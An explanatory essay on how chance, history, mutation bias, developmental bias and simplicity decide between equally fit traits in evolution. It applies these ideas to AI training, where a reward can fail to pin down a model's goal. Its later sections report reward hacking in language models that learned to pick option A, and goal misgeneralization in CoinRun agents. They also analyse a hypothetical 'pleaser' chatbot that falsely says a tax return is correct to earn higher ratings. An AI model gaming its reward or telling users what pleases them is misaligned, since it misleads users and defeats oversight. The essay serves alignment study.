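- The supply of mutations is how often changes in DNA produce each variant.
- Developmental bias is the tendency of an organism's development to turn those changes into some variants more readily than others.
- Simplicity bias is the tendency of a search process, such as evolution by random mutation, to reach outcomes with short descriptions more often than complex ones.

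These factors overlap. Chance operates in every population, and the other four factors change the odds. Simplicity bias, if living things show it, is a pattern in what mutation and development produce. It would let biologists predict which variants are common without first measuring how often each arises.

The experiments described here studied bacteria, molecules and the wings of flies. None of them measured motives, so anything they suggest about mothers is an inference from very different cases.

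### Chance

When two variants are equally fit, each one's probability of eventually replacing the other equals its present share of the population. In the riverbank example, where relief-seekers and carers each ended at just under half, either motive would have about an even chance of taking over. If four in five mothers had been relief-seekers, relief-seeking would have had about an 80 per cent chance of taking over.

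Drift is slow to eliminate one of two equally fit motives. In standard theory, a population that starts with equal shares of two equally fit variants takes about 2.8Ne generations, on average, to lose one of them. With an effective population size (Ne) of 10,000, that is about 28,000 generations, or 700,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Equal fitness can therefore leave a lasting mixture in which some mothers have one motive and some have the other, so human parents may not all ultimately want the same thing.

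### Bacteria with different pasts

Michael Travisano and colleagues (1995) measured the effects of chance and history in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*. Their bacteria came from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, in which twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* with a common ancestor grew in separate flasks on the sugar glucose. After 2,000 generations, Travisano and colleagues took one bacterium from each population and used its descendants to found three new populations. These 36 populations then grew for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

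This design separates three effects. A change in the average of all 36 populations would show adaptation to maltose. Differences between populations with different founders would show the effect of history. Differences among the three populations from each founder would show the effect of chance, because they began identical and lived in the same conditions.

The twelve founders were about equally fit on glucose, but their fitness on maltose varied widely. Their ancestors had not been exposed to maltose during the experiment, so selection in the experiment had not acted on how well they would grow on it. Similarly, before anyone invents the drug that ends distress, selection has not acted on how the relief-seeking mother and the caring mother would respond to it.

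After 1,000 generations on maltose, the populations had become much more alike in fitness, because the least fit at the start had improved most. But cell size, which mattered less to fitness, still depended on which founder a population came from, and chance had also produced differences between populations with the same founder.

If rescuing a child is like fitness in this experiment and the motive behind the rescue is like cell size, we should expect families of organisms with different pasts to converge on rescuing while keeping different motives. The comparison is loose, since cell size does not cause fitness the way a motive causes a rescue. Cell size was also relevant to selection. The LTEE, the website of Lenski's long-term experiment, lists it among the traits that evolved in parallel on glucose. Since chance and history affected cell size even though selection could affect it too,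 they should have a clearer effect on motives that are exactly equal in fitness.

Even fitness does not always converge. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* notes that selection on maltose reduced the differences in Travisano's experiment without erasing them. The paper's own experiment compared *E. coli* strains from nature, whose lineages had long been separate, with strains that differed only by a few introduced mutations. The natural strains consistently reached different final fitness in all four environments tested. The introduced mutations affected how fitness changed during the experiment but had little effect on its final level.

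Whether evolution looks repeatable also depends on what biologists count as the same outcome. Blount et al. (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, concluded that populations in laboratory experiments often evolve changes in the same genes, but less often the exact same mutations. They also found that as lineages accumulate differences, selection becomes less able to produce the same outcome in each. More recently, *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* found that separate populations of starving bacteria repeatedly evolved the same adaptations, and that mutations were often beneficial only in bacteria that had already acquired certain others.

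### Order of events

That last finding explains how the order of mutations can matter. Mutations can interact, so that one is useful only in the presence of another. If every mutation had the same effect on fitness whatever else the organism carried, an early mutation would not change the value of a later one. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* argues that evolution would then not depend meaningfully on history.

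The flasks holding Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli* contained citrate, which the species normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 30,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it. This might have been a rare chance event that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations in that population.

Lenski and his colleagues had frozen samples of the population throughout its history, so they could revive bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again. If the change had required only luck, early bacteria should have been as likely to make it as later ones. The Scientist's *Evolution loves history* reports that bacteria from the first 15,000 generations never evolved the ability, while some from later generations did. Earlier mutations had apparently made the change possible.

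Using citrate was a large advantage, so this is not a tie. *E. coli* adapting to heat comes closer, because different populations evolved different solutions to the same problem. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* describes an experiment in which 114 initially identical populations lived at 42.2 °C. Most adapted through mutations in one of two genes, *rpoB* or *rho*. Researchers then took five strains from each group and let them evolve for 1,000 generations at 19 °C. Which of the two genes had mutated in the heat accounted for 10 per cent of the later variation in relative fitness, and the particular founding strain accounted for another 23 per cent.

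The first motive to evolve can remove the advantage of the second. In a population of the indifferent mothers from the riverbank table, a mutation towards concern for the child has a fitness advantage of 0.03. If relief-seeking has already spread, the same mutation has no advantage, because the children it would have saved are being rescued anyway, and concern can then spread only by luck. The same would be true of a mutation towards relief-seeking if concern had evolved first.

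Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why humans want many things rather than only to leave descendants. Animals learned from rewards, such as the taste of fatty food, for millions of years before our ancestors could reason about distant consequences. When the ability to plan evolved, it helped our ancestors get things they already found rewarding. Replacing all those rewards with a single desire to leave descendants would have required rebuilding the whole system, but natural selection changes organisms a little at a time.

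This account is plausible, but it does not describe a tie in fitness. As with the squirrel that plans for winter, the brain needed for the rival motive did not yet exist, so the order of events determined which motive was available.

### Supply of mutations

Even if two motives are both available, mutations may produce one of them more often. The simplest models of this process assume that new mutations are rare, so that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, give the rate at which such a population changes from one variant to another as

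R = N·μ·π.

Here N is the population size, μ is the rate at which the new variant arises by mutation, and π is the probability that a new copy of it eventually spreads to the whole population. To compare two possible changes, A and B, we divide one rate by the other:

R_A / R_B = (μ_A / μ_B) · (π_A / π_B).

The population size cancels out. If A and B are equally fit, π_A and π_B are also equal, so only the mutation rates remain. Suppose indifferent mothers give birth to a relief-seeking daughter once in a million births and to a caring daughter once in five million. Each motive would be equally likely to spread once it appeared, but relief-seeking is five times as likely as caring to take over next, which gives it a chance of five in six, or about 83 per cent.

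Mutation can influence which motive evolves even when selection for rescuing children is very strong. Whichever useful motive first gets past the early risk of dying out will spread, and the motive that arises most often is most likely to be that one.

An experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* shows how large the effect can be. Researchers exposed 284 cultures to the antibiotic rifampicin and identified 35 mutations that made the bacteria resistant. They measured the mutation rates of 11 of these, which varied thirtyfold. The resistance mutations were all so beneficial that their estimated probabilities of spreading varied less than twofold, from 0.45 to 0.83. Cano and colleagues show that the number of times a mutation spread was roughly proportional to its mutation rate, and that the two that spread most often had only middling fitness.

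In another experiment, two strains of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* had lost the ability to move. One adapted through the same mutation more than 95 per cent of the time, and the other through mutations in several genes. The researchers suspected that a stretch of DNA in the first strain made that mutation unusually frequent. To test this, they altered the stretch without changing the protein it encoded, and the strain no longer adapted mainly through that mutation. When they built the original stretch into the other strain, that strain began to adapt mainly through the mutation.

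Such hotspots are extreme, but ordinary differences in mutation rates also matter. DNA has four chemical letters, and mutations that swap a letter for its closest chemical relative, called transitions, are more frequent than other swaps, called transversions. Each letter can undergo one transition and two transversions, so if mutation rates had no influence, we would expect about one transition for every two transversions among useful mutations. In *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017) collected useful protein changes that had evolved more than once. They counted 304 transitions and 83 transversions in laboratory experiments, and 132 transitions and 99 transversions in natural cases, such as insects' resistance to insecticides.

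In *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*, Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly mutation rates influence which adaptive changes occur, on a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (influence exactly proportional to the rates). They obtained values close to 1 for baker's yeast, *E. coli* and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Their simulations gave similar values when mutations were rare. The influence largely disappeared as the product of population size and mutation rate rose from about 0.01 to 1, because many useful mutations were present at once and the fittest tended to outcompete the others.

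This matters for animals, whose populations often contain much inherited variation. According to an older view in evolutionary biology, selection works mainly on such variation, and mutation rates have little influence on the result. That view may describe the evolution of behaviour better than the bacterial experiments do. In the mouse crosses, twelve regions of the genome affected parental care, so a change in motive might come from many genes with small effects.

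However, when two variants are equally fit, the effect persists even if mutations are plentiful. Suppose both kinds of useful daughter are born many times in every generation, with relief-seekers still five times as common as carers. Selection spreads both at the expense of indifferent mothers but does not change the ratio between them, so the population ends up with about five relief-seekers for every carer. If mutations were rare, one variant would be more likely to take over the whole population.

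A mutation bias can also use up the beneficial mutations it favours. *E. coli* naturally makes more transitions than an unbiased process would. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, engineered strains whose mutations ranged from 97 per cent transitions to 98 per cent transversions. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, strains that made more of the normally rare kinds of mutation had access to a wider set of beneficial ones, probably because beneficial mutations of the frequent kinds had already had time to arise and spread. If the same is true of motives, long-established ones should mostly be those that mutation produced easily.

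Nobody has measured how often mutations produce concern for a child or a desire for relief. Mutations that strengthen an existing response to a child's cry may be more common than mutations that create a new kind of concern. But if concern and distress share most of their mechanisms, as the discussion of parental care suggested they might, the rates could be similar.

### Developmental bias

A mutation changes DNA, and development turns that change into a difference in the animal. If development turns many different mutations into the same few variants, those variants will be common even if every mutation is equally frequent.

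Biologists can't measure this bias just from the differences among members of a species, because selection has already removed some of the variants. Rohner and Berger (2023), in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, avoided this problem by comparing the left and right wings of individual flies. Both wings have the same genes and grow in the same environment, so small differences between them must come from accidents of development. The most common differences show which changes in wing shape arise most readily during development.

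Researchers marked eleven points on each wing of 87 male black scavenger flies and calculated how much the left and right wings differed in several directions of shape change. They compared these differences with the variation in wing shape among 36 related species and subspecies. The species had diverged most in the directions in which a single fly's wings tended to differ. On a logarithmic scale, the left-right differences accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in divergence from one direction to another. The figure was 38 per cent for fruit flies and their relatives, whose ancestors separated from those of the scavenger flies about 64 million years ago.

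The pattern extends much further back. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* (Rohner and Berger, 2025) uses photographs and scientific drawings to compare the wings of more than 900 fly species across 185 million years of evolution. The correlation between left-right differences in the scavenger fly's wings and divergence between fly families was 0.87.

Developmental constraint does not seem to explain why wings evolved mainly in certain directions. If evolution had been held back because development supplied little variation in other directions, wings should have changed about as much as the supply allowed. Rohner and Berger calculate that, given the measured supply of mutations, wings changed about 10,000 times less than they would have by drift alone. Wings also did not evolve faster in the directions that development favours.

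A defender of constraint could reply that most of the variation is useless because the mutations behind it cause harm elsewhere in the body. To test this, Rohner and Berger bred 71 genetic lines of scavenger flies and measured traits such as survival, growth and lifespan. They found no link between wing shape and these traits, though they acknowledge they could have missed small effects.

They think past selection is a more plausible explanation. If selection has long favoured certain combinations of wing size and shape, it could have influenced how species diverged and also altered development so that accidents and mutations mostly produced tolerable wings. Across 127 species, wing shape does change with size in the directions that development favours. But the correlation between development and divergence was still 0.79 after Rohner and Berger removed the effect of size, and theorists disagree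 about how easily selection can alter the effects of future mutations. Constraint and selection may both have contributed.

The dispute affects what it would mean for development to decide between motives. If the bias is a constraint that selection did not shape, a mother's motive could depend on a quirk in how brains grow. If earlier selection did shape the bias, selection would have influenced her motive indirectly. For example, selection on distant ancestors, for reasons unconnected with rescuing children, might have produced brains in which mutations easily strengthen distress at cries. Selection would not have favoured relief-seeking over equally useful concern, but it would have made relief-seeking more likely to arise.

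A developmental bias does not prevent evolution in other directions. Scavenger flies from different latitudes differ in the relative width of their wings, probably as an adaptation to climate, and this difference lies largely outside the directions in which development most readily produces variation. So even if brain development produces relief-seeking more easily than concern, selection could still overcome that bias if concern were fitter.

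We know little about which motives development readily produces. The mouse crosses suggest that a single genetic change can alter several kinds of care at once. If that is typical, a general drive to tend pups could evolve more easily than a separate urge for each task. But the crosses were between two existing species, so they don't show what new mutations or accidents of development would produce.

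### Simplicity

Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, proposed a general rule about which outcomes random changes tend to produce. Many processes turn an input into an output, as a cell turns a sequence of RNA into a folded molecule. If P(x) is the probability that a random input produces the output x, their rule is approximately

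P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·K(x) − b).

K(x) measures the complexity of x by the estimated length of its shortest description. A pattern that repeats "black, white" a hundred times has a short description, while two hundred squares coloured at random may have no description shorter than a full list. The numbers a and b depend on the process, not the particular outcome, and a is greater than zero. If a = 1 and b = 0, an outcome with complexity 10 has a probability of at most about 1 in 1,000. For complexity 20, the limit is about 1 in a million.

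Random computer code shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose a program of ten binary digits can print a striped pattern, and the computer ignores anything after those digits. One random code in 2^10, or 1,024, begins with those ten digits and prints the pattern. If an irregular pattern requires twenty particular digits, only one code in 2^20 prints it. The simple pattern appears more often because more codes print it.

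The rule applies only to processes in which many inputs lead to the same output, and which are themselves simple compared with the outputs they can produce. Dingle and colleagues found the expected pattern in several such systems, including folded RNA and a model of the body's daily clock. The formula sets only an upper limit on how probable an outcome is. Under random sampling, complex outcomes can't be common, but a simple outcome can still be rare.

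In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Iain Johnston and colleagues looked for the pattern in evolved structures. Many proteins work in clusters, and symmetrical clusters are common. A symmetrical cluster can repeat the same kind of connection, so it needs fewer separate genetic instructions than an irregular one.

They examined this with a computer model in which square tiles stick together according to inherited rules. Sixteen squares can form more than 13 million different shapes, almost all of them irregular. When selection rewarded shapes only for reaching sixteen squares, the simulations still produced highly symmetrical shapes far more often than their small share of the possible shapes would suggest. The model is therefore an example of the kind of case at issue here, in which many outcomes are equally fit and another factor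 makes some of them much more likely.

RNA offers evidence from real molecules. Johnston and colleagues found that natural RNAs mostly fold into shapes that are simple compared with the range of possible shapes. How often a shape occurs in nature is also similar to how often random sequences produce it. This fits earlier work by Schaper and Louis. Cano and colleagues cite that work as showing that evolving populations find an RNA shape more easily if many sequences produce it.

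Selection could have contributed to these patterns too. A symmetrical protein cluster may be more stable, and a simple RNA shape may fold more reliably. The tile model shows that symmetry can become common without any such advantage, but it can't show how much of the symmetry in real proteins arose that way.

The rule is harder to apply to motives, because a motive can be simple to describe in words but difficult for development to produce. "Keep the child well" is short, but an animal can want this only if its brain can represent the child and what it means for him to be well. "Stop that sound" may need much less machinery in an animal that already hears and dislikes certain noises. The length of a description depends on which concepts the language already has words for, so a motive's length in English doesn't show how easily it could evolve.

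In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it was easier for genes to connect an existing reward to the taste of sugar than to a concept of nutrition. A motive to eat what is nutritious would have required genes that somehow supplied knowledge of what makes food healthy, even though it sounds as simple as a motive to eat what is sweet. They base this argument on what seems easy to build and do not offer a measurement. The two motives were also not exactly equal in fitness, because they would have led to different choices whenever a sweet food was harmful.

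The same uncertainty applies to which of the two mothers has the simpler motive. The hedonist has only one kind of ultimate desire, but her care for her child works through the extra step of distress. The pluralist, who also cares about her child for its own sake, has more kinds of ultimate desire but may need one connection fewer. We can't tell which motive is simpler in the sense that matters because researchers do not know how genes and development build each one.

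Evolution also changes existing animals rather than building new ones from genes chosen at random. So a motive's simplicity probably depends on how much a particular ancestor would have to change to produce it, and a motive that is simple for mice may not be simple for birds. Simplicity then depends partly on the order of earlier events.

### Where empathy may have come from

In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a conjecture about human empathy that combines several of these factors. They start with people wincing when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. They suppose that early humans worked out what others were thinking by using their own brains as models, taking on another person's knowledge and preferences and seeing what thoughts followed. On this account, the brain did not completely separate these imagined reactions from its own, so imagining another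 person's pain caused a little real discomfort. They suggest that selection later adapted the same machinery so that people could also model themselves.

They call this a guess and say the real history is probably more complicated, with roots that may go back long before primates. No experiment has tested the full sequence, but the five factors help identify what would have to be true for it to work.

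The conjecture depends on the order of events. Our ancestors had brains that produced pain and fear before they needed to predict one another's plans, so those brains could be reused for this. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Such aliens might track exactly how closely they were related to each individual and form alliances by explicit agreement, without developing a general feeling of kinship.

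The conjecture also assumes that reusing the brain to predict others was easier than building a separate system. Reuse could have been easier because it needed fewer mutations, because development readily connects existing circuits, or because "react as if you were in his place" is a short instruction for a brain that resembles his. These possibilities are hard to separate, and nobody has measured any of them in the evolution of empathy.

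Chance may explain why people do not fully separate imagined feelings from real ones. A person who could imagine another's pain without feeling any discomfort might have been just as good at detecting a traitor as someone who felt it. If the two were otherwise equally fit, luck could have decided which kind of brain spread. But someone who feels discomfort at another's pain may also help more often, which would affect fitness. Selection could then have favoured or opposed the feeling, even if it first appeared by accident.

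One rival account gives selection a larger role from the start. In *Empathy: Its ultimate and proximate bases*, Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal (2002) argue that perceiving another animal's state activates a similar state in the observer. They attribute its usefulness to group life and to the bond between parents and offspring, since a parent that responds strongly to its offspring's distress is more likely to keep them alive. On this view, empathy need not have begun as a side effect of predicting rivals.

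Evidence from other mammals makes it less likely that at least the simplest forms of empathy began in human politics. Dale Langford and colleagues (2006), in *Social modulation of pain as evidence for empathy in mice*, found that mice in pain showed stronger signs of it when a cagemate was also in pain. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this because they allow for older roots, but the story about friends and traitors would then explain only how empathy expanded after it began.

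In *Empathy is not in our genes*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018) argues that people learn to catch others' feelings mainly through social experience. For example, adults often imitate a baby's expressions, so the baby may learn to connect its own feelings with those expressions on other people's faces. If she is right, selection may still have produced an inherited ability to learn such connections, but no mutation for wincing at another's pain had to arise and spread.

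None of these accounts by itself settles what the mother on the riverbank wants. She may share her son's fear because her brain imitates his, because her ancestors' children survived when their parents felt it, or because she learned to feel it as a baby. In each case, she may wade in to end her own fear, or because the fear has made her care about him. An account of how empathy arose would also have to show which of these desires empathy produces.

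## Policies that a training reward cannot tell apart

Engineers who train AI systems often select on behaviour too. In outcome-based training, a system acts, a person or program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score is called the reward, and the resulting rule that maps what the system observes to what it does is called a policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs trained on that reward by playing against themselves have surpassed the best human players, although nobody told them which moves to prefer.

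The terms used for evolution have rough counterparts here:

| Evolution | Outcome-based training |
|---|---|
| Fitness | Reward |
| Ancestral conditions | Training distribution: the situations met in training, with their frequencies |
| Behaviour | Policy |
| Motive | Learned goal |

A learned goal is whatever inside a trained system, if anything, moves it towards some outcomes and away from others. *If Anyone Builds It* compares natural selection with gradient descent, the usual algorithm for adjusting parameters. Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves the score, including drives the programmers didn't want.

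Expected reward has the same form as the benefit side of the fitness formula. If p(s) is how often situation s comes up in training, and r(s, π(s)) is the reward for what policy π does there, the policy's expected reward is

J(π) = Σ p(s) · r(s, π(s)).

What a policy would do in a situation that never comes up in training adds nothing to this sum.

Equal reward in training can leave both a system's policy and its goal unknown. Two policies can produce the same actions throughout training and different actions elsewhere, so nobody knows which one training produced until they test the system in new situations. Those tests may still not reveal its goal, because different goals can lead to the same actions in every situation, inside training and outside it.

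### One policy, many goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of that set as a key difficulty. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every policy is optimal when all behaviour earns the same reward.

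A robot that values only reaching its goal can behave identically to one that also values progress for its own sake. Suppose a robot starts at the left end of a corridor with three positions, and there is a charger at the right end. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the charger, which ends the run, and points at each step count for only 0.9 times as much as points at the step before. Its best policy is to walk straight to the charger. Now add points for progress: 5.5 for moving from the left end to the middle, 5 for moving from the middle to the charger, and −4 for moving back from the middle to the left end. Standing still earns 1 point a step at the left end and 0.5 in the middle. After discounting, these extra points total exactly 10 whatever the robot does, even if it never moves, so they don't change which route is best.

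The general recipe is to give each position s a number Φ(s) and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the position to which action a leads and β is the discount, here 0.9. In the corridor, Φ is −10 at the left end, −5 in the middle and 0 at the charger.

For some agents this is the only ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving this in 2002 for a standard model in which agents choose better actions more often, but not always. The proof requires that the observer know how much the agent discounts future rewards and how actions change the situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that an observer who sees such an agent act under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover its reward except for an added constant. But Rawat and Rust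 still list the problem among the basic challenges that economics and machine learning share.

Rival goals often differ in which things are ends and which are means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the terms used earlier, her desire for vegetables is ultimate in the first case and instrumental in the second. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. The paper also describes a simple environment in which an agent has to pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a valuable one. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the agent's reward gives even slight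 credit to the intermediate state for what it leads to, the agent may stay there forever, which is the worst possible result for the person it serves.

People also pursue their goals imperfectly, which makes the inference harder. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy, sensibly or not. An observer sees only the policy π, so every pair for which p(R) = π fits the evidence. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. A mother who always rescues her son may want him safe and act sensibly, or she may want him to drown and always choose the action that serves that wish worst. Plantinga's Paul needed a new false belief for each new danger, but the mother can follow the same perverse rule every time, so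 observing her in more situations can't rule out the second explanation.

Simplicity does little to rule out the perverse mother. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the sensible mother into the perverse one takes two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward, so the two programs are almost equally long.

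Some empty descriptions are even shorter than the sensible one, on their account. One pairs a reward of zero with a planner that ignores the reward and carries out the policy. Another pairs a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does, and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward. Any pair that produces the policy must contain enough information to specify it, and these pairs add only a few instructions. An accurate description of a person's wants and biases has to contain more, such as how far an irrelevant number changes the price she will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine.

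Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that accurate descriptions are longer, and they support this with informal arguments. Their results also hold only for programming languages that they regard as reasonable, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is a single symbol. The argument from the two minus signs is harder to dispute. They conclude that inferring goals from behaviour requires assumptions about what agents tend to want and how competently they act, and that behaviour alone cannot justify those assumptions.

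In the riverbank drug test, we conclude that a mother who stays on the bank did not ultimately want her son safe. This conclusion depends on the assumption that she acts sensibly on what she wants. That is reasonable to assume about mothers because we know a good deal about people, but we would need separate evidence to assume it about a trained network.

### Two policies, one reward

When policies behave differently outside training, a suitable test can show which one a system has. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" therefore earned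 the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin may still bump into it, so an agent that often gets the coin may not be seeking it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment on the game, an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could have come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

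A little variety in training was enough to separate the two policies. Langosco and colleagues found that far more agents went for the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, scattered coins over only the rightmost fifth of each level, and the resulting agent pursued coins anywhere. In the formula for J(π), both changes raised p(s) above zero for situations in which the policies act differently.

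The test left the agent's goal uncertain, because an agent that runs past the coin might be heading right or heading for the tall wall at the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments, which favoured "move right" over "move to the wall".

### When option A was always correct

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (August 2026) created the same kind of tie in language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, they turned mathematical word problems into 1,266 multiple-choice training questions with four options each. In one version of the training, the correct answer was always option A. In the other, the questions and options were the same, but the correct answer could be in any position. No question had a wrong answer marked as right, so checking the training data item by item would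 not have revealed a problem.

The ten trained models came from three families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion) and Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion). The training method generates several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Models earned reward for choosing the correct option and for using the required format, but not for the quality of their working. The test had 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions, so a model that solved every problem would choose A about a quarter of the time, and a model that always chose A would get about a quarter of the questions right.

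Many models learned to choose A. After training with shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67 per cent of the test questions right and chose A 33 per cent of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it got 26 per cent right and chose A 99 per cent of the time. Between the same two conditions, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent, and its rate of choosing A rose from 26 to 94 per cent. But the larger Qwen2.5 models, trained on the same reward, still solved the problems and seldom took the shortcut. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine which policy a model learns.

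Solving the problem earns the same reward as choosing A only if the model never makes a mistake. A model that solves 67 per cent of the problems would miss the reward on a third of the training questions, whereas choosing A earns it every time. Training therefore favoured the shortcut for weaker models, much as selection would favour a more reliable motive for rescuing children. For the larger models, the two policies came closer to earning the same reward.

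Some models that chose A could still do the mathematics. When Qwen2.5-3B had to compare the prices of two juice boxes, it correctly worked out that they differed by 2 dollars, which was option D, but then answered A, which was 3. Mishra and colleagues counted such cases in two ways. They compared the last number in the model's working with the correct answer, and they had a second language model judge whether the working supported the right solution. The table gives, for four of the models, the share of test questions on which the model reasoned correctly but chose a wrong option.

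| Model | Number check, answers shuffled | Number check, always A | Judge, answers shuffled | Judge, always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |

The two methods give very different estimates for Qwen2.5-3B, so the true share is uncertain, but both show a large rise for every model here except the 14-billion-parameter one. The reward therefore did not distinguish between at least three policies: solve the problem and choose its answer, choose A without solving it, or solve it and choose A anyway.

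The habit also spread beyond mathematics. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 per cent of the time after the biased training and 27 per cent after the shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues then asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The biased version of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 attempts when it was option A, but never when it was option B. Swapping the options distinguished a preference for the content from a preference for the position, just as silencing a leak distinguished between the beaver's possible motives.

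Another 200 steps of training with shuffled answers fixed some models but not others. Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing in 70 per cent of attempts when that was option A. This result comes from one question put to one small model. Mishra and colleagues also designed the shortcut to be as easy to find as possible, so a weaker pattern in the training data might have had less effect.

### Reading the task from the weights

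If a system's behaviour in training does not reveal what it has learned, an engineer could try looking inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) tested a direct way of doing this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the positions and spreads of the groups differed between tasks. They then trained a second program to identify a network's task from its weights, the parameters that set the strength of its connections. With enough networks for a reliable result, the program did no better than guessing. A more flexible version also failed.

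Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals have no unique signature in a network's weights, because too many different settings can serve the same goal. The simulated lobster circuits, which produce one rhythm in many different ways, make that plausible. But Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure might lie in the programs they used to read the weights. A network's weights determine what it does, so if the two sets of networks sorted points differently, the weights contained that difference, even if it was hard to extract. Giving every network the same points and watching how it sorted them might well have revealed its task. It is also doubtful that the networks had goals at all, since they only sorted points and did not act to bring anything about. The experiment shows that one crude method failed on very simple networks, and it did not include methods that examine a network's activity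 while it works.

Their wider position is that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is directed at a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and one can always divide the possibilities more finely. But many of the finer possibilities lead to different behaviour in some test, such as replacing the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand. The difficulty is serious only when no test would separate the goals, or when the experimenter has not thought of the right test.

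### Helping the user and pleasing the user

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such data fit the goal of being helpful and the goal of getting people to say you were helpful equally well.

Suppose a model checks tax returns and its reward is the user's rating, from 0 to 1. A helper policy tells the user whether the return is right, while a pleaser policy says whatever will earn the best rating. The ratings in this table are invented, and the last column shows the score an accountant would give after checking the return.

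| Case | Helper | Pleaser | User's rating (helper, pleaser) | Accountant's score (helper, pleaser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The return is correct | says so | says so | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| It has an error that she will find before rating | points it out | points it out | 0.9, 0.9 | 1, 1 |
| It has an error that she will find only after rating | points it out | says it is correct | 0.6, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two policies differ only when the error is discovered late, and both earn an average reward of 0.97 if 70 per cent of the training cases are of the first kind and 30 per cent are of the second.

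Adding such cases to the training does not help if the user's rating remains the reward. With 60 per cent correct returns, 30 per cent early discoveries and 10 per cent late ones, the helper averages 0.93 and the pleaser still averages 0.97, so the training now favours pleasing. In CoinRun, moving the coin worked because the reward still depended on reaching the coin. Here the reward depends on the user's opinion, so the extra cases also need a better score, such as the accountant's. With that score as the reward, the helper averages 1 and the pleaser 0.9.

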